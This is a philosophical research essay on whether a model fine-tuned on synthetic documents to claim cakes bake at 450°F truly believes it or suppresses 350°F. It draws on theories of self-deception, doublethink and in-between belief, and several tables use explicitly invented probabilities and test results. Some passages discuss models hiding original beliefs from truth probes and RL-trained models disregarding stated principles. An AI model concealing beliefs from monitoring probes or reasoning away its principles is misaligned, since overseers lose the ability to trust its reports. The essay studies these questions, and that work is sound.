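Several tests are more convincing than one only if they can fail for different reasons. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), sentiment scores from different language models had a correlation of 0.85 with one another, but their combined score had a correlation of only 0.29 with a traditional measure based on word lists. The models may therefore agree partly because they share a method. Indirect tests of the cake model could agree for the same reason if one language model grades them all. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings as its main standard because language models acting as judges may share biases.

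*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions from measurement theory. Tests of the same property should agree with each other, and they should agree more closely than tests of different properties do. The defence test for emergent misalignment does not clearly meet the second condition, because the models defended falsehoods about neutral facts as well as the falsehoods they seemed to have absorbed.

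A calculation shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose a researcher considers belief revision and suppression equally likely before testing the cake model. The model then uses 450°F in three tasks: an oven program, a choice of mould and a maintenance estimate. Each task alone has an 80% chance of this result if the model has revised its belief and a 20% chance if it is suppressing 350°F, so each result favours revision by 4 to 1. Treating the tasks as independent gives odds of

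4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1,

or a 98% probability of revision.

But a block broad enough to affect the oven program will probably affect the other tasks too. Suppose that a suppressing model that uses 450°F in the first task has a 70% chance of using it in the second, and then a 90% chance in the third. For a revised model, the corresponding chances are 90% and 95%. The odds are then

(0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.684 / 0.126 ≈ 5.4 to 1,

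or an 84% probability of revision. The three tasks together provide only slightly more evidence than the first one did.

The mistake becomes serious when a different kind of test gives a conflicting result. Suppose the researcher removes a small component and the model answers 350°F again. This happens in 50% of suppressing models and 5% of revised ones, so it favours suppression by 10 to 1. The researcher who counted the tasks as independent still has odds of 6.4 to 1 in favour of revision, a probability of 86%. Starting from the correct odds, the probability of revision is 35%, and suppression is the better explanation.

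Even that answer is misleading if the calculation leaves out in-between belief. The next table gives all three readings the same starting probability. Each value in the final column is the product of the two chances in that row, divided by the sum of the products for all rows. This assumes that, within each reading, the result of removing the component doesn't depend on the task results.

| Reading | Chance of using 450°F in all three tasks | Chance that removal restores 350°F | Final probability |
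|---|---|---|---|
| Belief revision | 0.684 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Suppression | 0.126 | 0.50 | 19% |
| In-between belief | 0.40 | 0.60 | 71% |

The conflicting results now favour in-between belief, because it is the only explanation under which both are fairly likely. This conclusion depends heavily on the invented probabilities, and nobody has measured the real ones for a model like this.

Researchers could estimate these chances by running all the tests on models whose state they know better. One set would have deliberately suppressed answers, like Kaleem's models, and another would have learned true facts in the ordinary way. Counting how often the models in each set pass all three tasks gives the combined chance directly, without assuming that the tasks are independent. The row for in-between belief is the hardest to fill in, because researchers have no agreed way to build a model that is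 known to have such a belief.

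## Self-deception and doublethink as comparisons

People, like models, can give conflicting evidence of what they believe. Someone can sincerely insist that their marriage is happy and still search their partner's pockets. Philosophers often explain such cases as self-deception, and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes a disciplined version called doublethink. A cake model that defends 450°F in debate but uses 350°F to choose a mould seems similar, but people who deceive themselves or practise doublethink have some reason to adjust their own beliefs, and the model may not.

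### The static and dynamic paradoxes

Self-deception is hard to explain if we treat it like deceiving another person. A seller who passes off a plated ring as solid gold knows it is plated and tries to make the buyer believe otherwise. In *Real self-deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1997) explains two paradoxes that follow if the seller and buyer are the same person. The static paradox is that this person must believe at once that the ring is solid gold and that it isn't. The dynamic paradox is that they must carry out a plan to mislead themselves while knowing the plan, which ought to make it fail.

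Self-deception that is spread over time avoids both paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of an official who destroys incriminating records, plants false diary entries, and has forgotten doing so by the time investigators arrive a year later, so the official sincerely believes the diary. Belief revision in a model also avoids paradox, because the model believes 350°F before fine-tuning and 450°F afterward. A paradox could arise only if the model believed both answers at the same time.

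### Davidson's divided mind

Donald Davidson, who wrote several essays on irrationality in the 1980s, accepted that self-deceivers hold two contradictory beliefs. He argued that nobody can accept a contradiction while seeing it as one, but that a person can believe each half without putting the two together.

In his example, Carlos has failed his driving test twice and knows that the evidence points to another failure. The thought is painful, so he dwells on his own charm and his acquaintance with the examiner until he believes he will pass. He stays aware of the evidence, because that awareness motivates the effort that sustains his belief.

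Carlos normally believes whatever his total evidence best supports. His wish to avoid pain causes him to set this rule aside, but gives him no reason to think the rule is wrong. Davidson thought that one mental state could cause another without being a reason for it only if something separated the two. This is ordinary between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to visit my garden, my wish causes your curiosity without being your reason for coming. Davidson placed a similar boundary inside a single mind. It marks where reasoning fails to connect Carlos's two beliefs. It does not divide his mind into little agents or fixed territories, since both beliefs draw on the same large body of knowledge about tests.

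A fine-tuned model would fit this account only if each temperature supported its own inferences and both were active in the same run. Traces of both temperatures would not be enough, because an internal state can carry information without being a belief, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues. A model that used 350°F on one occasion and 450°F on another might only be inconsistent over time, which Davidson found much less puzzling.

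Researchers would also have to find a barrier between the two beliefs. Davidson held that erasing such a boundary would destroy one of the beliefs, so if they removed the barrier, the model should detect the conflict and give one belief up. If they removed only a component that blocked 350°F, the model should start giving that answer.

In the strongest cases that Davidson describes, the original belief also sustains the false one. If this were true of the model, erasing its representation of 350°F should weaken its preference for 450°F. That result would be striking but not decisive. A model that counts an old token and adds a constant, like the one Jain and colleagues considered, also needs its old answer to produce the new one, and there is no reason to call that self-deception.

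In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen defends Davidson against two objections from the philosopher John Heil. Heil objects that a divided mind looks implausible once the metaphor is spelled out, and that irrationality can be explained without dividing the mind. The first objection has less force for a language model, because researchers can look for separate pathways directly. The second is harder to answer, because a rule that covers some questions about cakes and misses others could produce the same split without any barrier between beliefs.

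### Mele's biased handling of evidence

Mele drops the assumptions that create the paradoxes. In one ordinary sense, deceiving people just means causing them to believe something false. Mele once mistakenly believed that some keys were on a desk and told his son so, unintentionally deceiving him in this sense.

Self-deception, on this view, usually happens when a desire distorts how someone handles evidence. An author whose paper has met with rejection misreads sound criticism as misunderstanding. A student in love interprets a refusal as playing hard to get. A wife's attention slides away from signs of her husband's affair, and a historian who wants Plato on her side finds obscure support while missing obvious evidence against it. None of them has to start by believing the truth. Mele gives four conditions that are together enough for someone to enter self-deception:

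1. The belief they acquire is false.
2. Their motivation biases how they treat relevant data.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, not through some freak chain of events.
4. The data they possess support the opposite belief better.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele later added that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance of being wrong and that the belief comes from reflective reasoning that the person wrongly thinks is sound.

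An experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which Mele finds especially persuasive, shows how to test for motive. Kunda had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, whom the article did not threaten, showed no such difference. In another study, where the article described only a modest danger, heavy consumption made no difference to the women's judgements.

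For the cake model, the first thing to look for is biased weighing of evidence. Researchers could show it a passage supporting 450°F and, separately, an equally strong passage supporting 350°F. If the first raises the log-odds of 450°F against 350°F by Δ₊ and the second lowers them by Δ₋, the bias is

B = Δ₊ − Δ₋.

With a rise of 1.5 and a fall of 0.3, B would be 1.2. But anyone who is sure of a fact will discount evidence against it, often rightly. If a control copy trained on documents supporting 350°F also favours its own answer by 1.2, ordinary confidence explains the result. Mele also notes that people have "cold" biases, which operate without any motive, such as a tendency to notice confirming evidence. Finding a motive would require a design like Kunda's, in which two copies read the same passage but only one has anything to lose if it is true.

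*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) comes closest to showing such an effect. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to prefer, for example, safe or risky options, then gave them written principles that required the opposite choice. Whichever option the training favoured, the models increasingly disregarded the principles as training went on, and a judge model found more motivated reasoning in their explanations. A trained preference can therefore distort a model's reasoning about what to choose, but the experiment doesn't show that it distorts what the model accepts as fact. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses probes to look for motivated reasoning in a model's activations before and after it writes out its reasoning, an approach that could help test this.

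Very little work applies theories of self-deception to language models. *AI Deception* (2023) makes the most direct connection, suggesting that self-deception may have begun to emerge in models' unfaithful reasoning. In one of its examples, from Turpin and colleagues, the correct option in earlier questions had been (a), and a model invented convoluted reasons for choosing (a) again. This looks more like a cold bias than self-deception, since nothing indicates that the model wanted (a) to be right. Philosophical work has concentrated on deceiving others. For instance, *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) requires a deceiver to be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. No one appears to have tested Davidson's or Mele's account on models with implanted claims.

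### Reactions that conflict with answers

Mele also criticises experiments that seem to show people holding contradictory beliefs. The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices, and the listeners sometimes failed to recognise their own. Even when they denied that a voice was theirs, their skin responded in a way that normally accompanies recognition. Mele replies that the body may react to a familiar voice without the person believing, even unconsciously, that it is their own. Another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances.

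The same question arises when a truth probe scores 350°F as more likely to be true but the model writes 450°F. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition addresses it by requiring that the signal also guide what the model does.

Conflicting behaviour can also come from doubt. A husband who says his wife is faithful but treats her with suspicion may believe what he says and still think there is a significant chance he is wrong. Similarly, a cake model that recommends 450°F but tells the reader to check for burning after ten minutes may have limited confidence in 450°F without believing that 350°F is correct.

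### Doublethink

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston Smith rewrites old newspapers so that they agree with whatever the ruling Party now claims. Before the government cuts the chocolate ration, he replaces its promise not to cut it with a warning that a cut is likely. The Party also says that Oceania, his country, has never been allied with Eurasia, but Winston remembers an alliance only four years earlier.

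People who remember inconvenient facts need doublethink. They hold two opinions, know that the two contradict each other, and believe both. They forget an inconvenient fact, recall it when they need it, and promptly forget it again. Finally, they use doublethink on the doublethink itself, so they are no longer aware of having adjusted anything.

On Davidson's account, nobody can accept a contradiction while recognising it as one, so the first part of doublethink cannot describe a single moment. The forgetting makes doublethink easier to understand, because a person can hold the two beliefs at different times. In a model, this would look like context-dependent switching that the model does not report. The cake model would give 350°F when a task depended on it, return to 450°F afterwards, and deny that anything had changed.

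The denial is difficult to test across separate conversations. Unless developers have added memory, a model has no access to its other conversations, so it cannot forget what it said in them. Researchers should instead get both answers in one conversation, perhaps by requesting an oven program and then a recipe, and ask the model whether the answers agree. If it admits the conflict, it has merely been inconsistent. If it denies the conflict but spots the same kind of mismatch in its answers about bread, something is interfering with its judgement about cakes in particular, which would be closer to doublethink.

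Even then, the model may have no record of the switching that it could hide. In an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, people held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear. The experimenters then told some of them that an increase in tolerance indicated a healthy heart, and told others that a decrease did. On a second attempt, many people's tolerance changed in the favourable direction, and most denied trying to change it. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them unconsciously knew what they were doing. Mele argues that wanting a good result could have changed their behaviour without their believing, at any level, that they were trying to change it.

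The rewritten newspapers may be a better comparison for SDF than doublethink. A reader too young to remember the alliance with Eurasia simply believes a falsehood. Similarly, a model that never learned the original answer of 350°F could accept the synthetic documents without holding two conflicting answers. Doublethink is an apt comparison only if the cake model still treats the original answer as correct.

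### Training pressure as a motive

Kunda's heavy coffee drinkers and Carlos would all find the truth unwelcome. The cake model's developers wanted it to say 450°F, but nothing suggests that the predecessor model had a stake in baking temperatures. It is also hard to tell whether any model has such a stake. Smith and colleagues argue that claims about the beliefs and goals of current models are difficult to support at best, and that the evidence may not be able to settle them.

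A possible reply is that training pressure plays the part of motive, favouring whatever changes make "450" more likely just as Carlos's wish favours comforting thoughts. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, offers some support for this by defining deception without requiring an intention. Certain female fireflies imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. They need not intend to mislead, because natural selection has given the signal that function. Krstić allows comparable selection processes to create functions too. People deceive themselves, on this account, when three things are true:

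1. They act under the influence of a desire, emotion or interest, or as part of a strategy that may not be conscious.
2. The function of the act in that context is to mislead.
3. They end up misled because of it.

Ordinary assertion-level fine-tuning doesn't clearly meet the first condition, since training pressure is not itself a desire or strategy of the model. It doesn't clearly meet the second either, because training selects for the answer and not for its power to mislead. The firefly gets her meal only if the signal misleads the male, whereas the training loss falls as "450" becomes more probable, whether or not anyone believes it.

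The reply would work better for a model that developers also penalised whenever a truth probe detected disbelief. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved for a similar reason, because people who are unaware of their own deception don't show the nervousness that gives liars away. Mele points out that an unconscious true belief might still produce that nervousness, so a deceiver would do better without the belief. Training against a probe could likewise remove the original answer or move it to where the probe no longer detects it. Only the second outcome could leave the conflicting beliefs that Davidson's account requires.

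### Indoctrination and rote profession

If the motive is the trainer's, indoctrination is a more natural comparison. A teacher who repeatedly presents one side of a question, with ready answers to objections, can give pupils a belief without any self-deception on their part. SDF is much like this, since its documents supply the arguments that models later use to defend the claim.

Pupils who accept such teaching need not be irrational. Davidson held that people can deliberately make themselves believe something and still be rational afterwards, provided they have forgotten the evidence against it or now have good enough evidence for it. The same should apply when somebody else causes the belief. Mele's fourth condition is also hard to apply, because it is unclear whether the model's evidence still favours 350°F after SDF, especially as the model has no list of its training documents.

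Rote profession means repeating a required statement without taking a view on it, like a pupil reciting a creed in a language they don't understand. The comparison fits a model that has learned only a narrow rule from direct assertion training. Unlike suppression, rote profession doesn't require an opposing belief, so it also fits a model whose original answer was destroyed.

Self-deception is not clearly distinct from these alternatives, because some philosophers deny that self-deceivers fully believe what they claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists proposals that self-deceivers are pretending, imagining or in a state of in-between belief. Indoctrination raises a similar question, because the term describes how people learn a claim but not what happens to their earlier views. Some people come to believe the claim, while others keep their doubts to themselves or merely recite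 it.

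## Whether there is a fact about what the model believes

Comparisons with people don't settle what the cake model believes, and better tests may not either. "We can't tell what the model believes" could mean any of three things.

The mildest possibility is ignorance. The model may be suppressing its belief that cakes bake at 350°F, or it may have revised that belief, and researchers haven't yet run the tests that would show which. Another possibility is ambiguity. The question may be incomplete until someone specifies what they need the answer for, or whether "the model" means the network of weights, the assistant persona it produces, or a single conversation. Each completed question could then have a plain answer. The most radical possibility is indeterminacy. On this view, researchers could know how the model would respond in every situation and how every component contributes, and there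 would still be no further fact about whether it believes that cakes bake at 450°F.

### A fully tested model

Indeterminacy is easiest to assess when little about the case is unknown. Suppose researchers have tested the cake model thoroughly and obtained the invented results below. Each task starts a new conversation, and every answer that doesn't fit 450°F fits 350°F.

| Task | Answers that fit 450°F |
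|---|---|
| Direct question | 97% |
| Defending its answer in a debate | 90% |
| Oven program | 88% |
| Choosing a baking mould | 15% |
| Finding the error in a recipe that says 450°F | 20% |

Within a conversation, 95% of the model's later answers keep to whichever temperature it used first. A truth probe scores 450°F as true while the model answers direct questions and 350°F as true while it chooses moulds. Switching off one component, A, makes the model answer 350°F to direct questions but doesn't change its choice of moulds. Switching off another, B, makes it choose moulds that can withstand 450°F but doesn't change its direct answers. New questions give the same results, as does a second model trained on the same documents. A control copy trained on documents supporting 350°F uses 350°F throughout.

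### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions, and calls the cluster that people associate with a given belief its stereotype. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having the belief. How closely someone must match the stereotype, and in which respects, depends on why we are asking whether they have the belief.

Other dispositions work like this without puzzling anyone. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes a computer that is almost always stable but tends to be unstable after printing. It is stable enough for a child who wants to play games on a plane, but not for a friend who needs to print a dissertation. If we carefully describe when it is likely to crash, nobody thinks we have left out a hidden fact about whether it is really stable.

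The paper's main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never seem bright to her, she is more surprised when one of them makes a good point than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change. Schwitzgebel considers four other accounts of what she believes.

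- Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that she believes in equality, because belief is what guides her considered judgements. Gendler calls her automatic reactions "aliefs". Schwitzgebel replies that this division is artificial. Habits often respond to evidence, as when someone who has started parking in a new place walks there without thinking, and considered judgements often resist it.
- David Hunter would say that she believes the view she rejects, since it shapes most of her behaviour. This leaves out what she concludes when she thinks carefully.
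- Darrell Rowbottom would say that her belief shifts with the situation. That gives no answer about what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking of something else. Nor does it cover the moment when she undervalues a black student's essay on intellectual equality while agreeing with its conclusion.
- Brie Gertler would say that she believes both. Schwitzgebel thinks this only adds confusion once someone has described the respects in which Juliet does and doesn't act like an egalitarian.

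He concludes that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent.

The same choices arise for a model that asserts 450°F but makes inferences from 350°F. Giving priority to its explicit judgements would favour 450°F, but this is less convincing than for Juliet, because the developers trained the model to make those statements. Giving priority to its behaviour doesn't produce a single answer, since the oven programs fit 450°F and the moulds fit 350°F. The shifting view does better here than with Juliet, because the model mostly keeps to one temperature within a conversation and does nothing between conversations that corresponds to mowing the lawn. But a developer still needs the overall profile to know what to expect from the next conversation.

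A single circumstance excused Stingy Joe's denial, but choosing moulds and correcting recipes have no obvious circumstance in common that would excuse the model's use of 350°F in both. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model therefore has an in-between belief, and the results in the table are already the answer to what it believes about cakes.

His account is harder to apply to AI because some of the dispositions, such as feeling surprised, are conscious. He gives these a central role, partly to deal with imagined creatures that have beliefs about the weather but can't act on them. If the cake model isn't conscious, it has none of these dispositions, so it can't fully match the stereotype for any belief, even that Paris is in France. Calling it in between about cakes then wouldn't distinguish cakes from any other subject.

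In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel still holds that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, and on cognitive states that he ultimately explains in those terms. But he considers what a version focused on behaviour would imply for robots and language models. Leaving out conscious experience restores the contrast that researchers need, because the cake model then matches the stereotype for believing that Paris is in France almost completely, but the stereotype for believing the 450°F claim only in part.

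### Conflicting beliefs in storage

The main alternative is representationalism, which holds that believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role in thought and action. Schwitzgebel argues that this view handles mixed cases badly, because a representation seems to be either present or absent. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) reply that representationalists needn't suppose the mind keeps all its beliefs in one place.

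On one account, people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He had never considered the three beliefs together. On this account, someone like Juliet has both an egalitarian belief, which she uses when she plans and speaks, and a racist one, which drives her less deliberate behaviour.

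They also distinguish between losing a belief and losing access to it. A person who can no longer recall an old friend's name may still pick it out of a list. Access comes in degrees too. A representation may be available to many mental systems or only one, easily or with effort, and in many situations or few. They think the question of what someone believes seems to have no answer in Schwitzgebel's examples because he leaves out these details.

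This approach is attractive because it explains behaviour as well as describing it. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a disposition to act likewise needs a mental event to set it off, and that the best candidate is the activation of a representation. The form of the representation also matters. People sort playing cards faster and more accurately when told to pile up the spades and clubs than when told to pile up the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions produce the same pile.

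In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) divide the in-between cases into three groups. These groups suggest different causes for a mixed result in the cake model.

| Cause of the mixed behaviour | Human example | What it might look like in the cake model |
|---|---|---|
| Poor access to a stored belief | Someone recognises an old friend's name but can't recall it | It gives 350°F only when that figure is among the options |
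| Conflicting beliefs | Antonio believes in a higher power in church but not in a debate | It defends 450°F in one kind of task and 350°F in another |
| A belief in tension with a more automatic state | Ben knows a bridge is closed but drives towards it out of habit | It reasons from 450°F but writes "350" in a familiar recipe format |

These causes call for different tests and different repairs, so the classification is useful even to someone who regards all three as in-between belief.

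Moore and Botterill also object that most beliefs don't have a stereotype. Someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. may go back to sleep or rush for a train, depending on what they want. This is a serious problem for a general theory of belief, but less so for the tests of the cake model. A request for a mould that won't melt specifies the goal, so the tests only need to show which temperature the model relies on to meet it.

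The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect everyday yes-or-no descriptions of belief to fail in many cases, although they think there are deeper facts about what people believe. Moore and Botterill say that having a representation doesn't settle what someone believes as a whole person, and that there may be no clear answer. Schwitzgebel argues that a representation can play only part of the role a belief should have, so representationalists should accept in-between cases too. The two sides disagree most about whether those cases need to be explained in terms of stored contents.

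### What a stored belief would be in a network

A language model has no file containing the sentence "cakes bake at 350°F". In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) suggest that its standing representations would be in the weights, while the activations would hold the ones in use at a given moment. The evidence is much better for activations. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. But Othello-GPT works out the position afresh from the moves in each game, so this result doesn't show how a belief would be stored in the weights.

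Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, raises two problems that apply here. One is how to say which of many nearly equivalent contents someone has stored. A model that uses 450°F will probably also agree that cakes bake above 400°F and above 401°F, and it is unlikely to have a separate representation for each. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat this as an empirical question, because retrieving a stored belief should usually take less time than inferring a new one. That test is hard to apply to a standard language model, which passes every token through the same layers and so spends about as long on an easy token as on a hard one. Researchers could instead check how early in the layers the answer appears and whether the model has to write out intermediate steps, though a stored answer might also appear late.

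The other problem is identifying which representation causes a particular inference or action. This is easier in a network than in a brain, because researchers can change components and repeat the same run. It would be reasonable to count a set of weights, possibly scattered, as a stored belief if changing them changes the model's answers in several tasks that depend on the fact, without changing its answers about unrelated facts. The model should also treat the content as true when producing its output, in line with Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition.

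Components A and B in the invented results are candidates, but they don't yet meet this standard. Component A might contain the figure 450°F, or it might be a switch that selects between answers stored elsewhere. Elhelo and colleagues found that even ordinary knowledge about Paris may be spread over different weights for different tasks, so having two components isn't enough to show two beliefs. The cake model would be unusual because its different sets of weights support incompatible answers.

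### Interpretivism and quasi-belief

Interpretivism, the view behind Dennett's definition of belief, is also associated with Davidson. Interpretivists attribute to a system whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, regardless of its internal structure. A rough way to apply this to the invented results is to count how many of the model's answers each attribution would predict.

If the five tasks are equally common, "it believes 450°F" predicts the average of the five figures in the table, or 62% of answers. "It believes 350°F" predicts the other 38%. A longer description, with 450°F for the first three tasks and 350°F for the last two, predicts 88%. The ranking also depends on who uses the model. Suppose a shop selling bakeware uses it, and nine in ten of its requests are for moulds while the rest are direct questions. Then "it believes 450°F" predicts

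0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 15% ≈ 23%

of answers, and "it believes 350°F" predicts 77%. The model hasn't changed, so this is a case of ambiguity. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about a child who has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 without being sure who the Pilgrims were. For someone predicting the result of a history quiz she believes it, while for other purposes it would be misleading to say so. Her state of mind is the same in both cases.

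Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two possible replies. The first is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it by saying things it doesn't believe. That would be a form of suppression or concealment, but nothing in the invented results indicates that people who ask about moulds would be better pleased by 350°F. The second is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. This fits the invented model well, since it keeps to one temperature in 95% of its later answers within a conversation.

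In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers also argues that users interact with something tied to a conversation, not with the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. He says it has quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has a genuine belief. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, though they may have none on subjects where their behaviour is too erratic.

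The term lets researchers ask which temperature guides the model without first settling whether models can believe anything. But it can also apply to very simple systems. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and thinks philosophers must eventually decide which systems have real beliefs and desires. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, makes the related objection that interpretivism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), however, argues that everyday practice gives some support for attributing beliefs to language models, provided that belief doesn't require anything as demanding as consciousness.

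This dispute makes little difference to how we classify the cake model. Someone who decides it has only quasi-beliefs still has to say whether it quasi-believes 350°F, 450°F, both or neither.

### Where the verdicts differ

Each view gives a different description of the same invented results.

| View | What "the model" refers to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel | The network | In between, with nothing to add once the profile is complete |
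| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | The network | Believes both temperatures, if A and B draw on separately stored answers |
| Moore and Botterill | The network | May store both, with no clear answer about what it believes overall |
| Interpretivism | The network | Neither belief explains its behaviour well across all tasks |
| Chalmers | One conversation | Quasi-believes 450°F in some conversations and 350°F in others |

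None of these verdicts supports the claim that the model believes 350°F and is hiding it, or the claim that 450°F has fully replaced 350°F. They differ on how many beliefs there are and what holds them, and further findings would affect each verdict differently.

Suppose the researchers discover that A and B are switches in a single circuit that calculates a temperature from the type of task, and that neither temperature is stored separately. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account would no longer support attributing two stored beliefs, but the verdicts that depend on behaviour would stay the same. Suppose instead that the model starts switching temperatures within conversations. Chalmers's approach would no longer give a clear answer, since a single conversation would be as mixed as the network, while Schwitzgebel's verdict would hardly change.

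### In-between belief and ignorance

Schwitzgebel distinguishes in-between belief, where there is no fact about whether someone believes something, from cases where we just don't know whether they do. His example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies that he does to a friend over lunch, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel says we can know everything about how Geraldine thinks, feels and acts and still find that neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is right.

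Further testing should also give different results under the two diagnoses. The standard error on a rate of 15% is about 5.6 percentage points after 40 attempts at choosing a mould, and about 0.6 points after 4,000. The extra attempts make the rate much less uncertain, but the 82-point gap between moulds and direct questions remains. If the model were simply suppressing 350°F, more varied tests should begin to show what triggers the block.

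Researchers who conclude that a model has an in-between belief can therefore turn out to be wrong. They might later find that the model uses 450°F only when the text mentions cakes and temperatures together, and that removing this cue brings back 350°F in direct questions, debates and oven programs. The cue would then explain all the answers that fit 450°F, and suppression would be the better description.

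However, the sceptic is right about many real cases, including the model that learned an inverse cube law of gravity. Without evidence that its split was stable, we can say only that we don't know yet, and calling the model in between would claim too much. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's complaint about missing details fully applies here.

Two cake models could behave identically in every possible situation even if one had two stored answers and the other had a single circuit that calculates both. On a representationalist view, the models may differ in what they believe, but on Schwitzgebel's view they can't, unless the internal difference also affects conscious experience. No test of behaviour could settle this disagreement, and full knowledge of the circuits wouldn't help, because both sides already accept that the circuits differ.

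Schwitzgebel doesn't think such a dispute has a factually correct answer. He compares asking what belief really is with asking whether an ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game. He recommends choosing the concept that is most useful for a given purpose, and accepts that representational accounts will sometimes be more useful than his own. A developer who wants to remove the last traces of 350°F needs to know whether and where the model stores it. A baker who wants to know whether to trust the model's advice on moulds needs to know the overall pattern of its answers, and would learn nothing more from being told which temperature it really believes.
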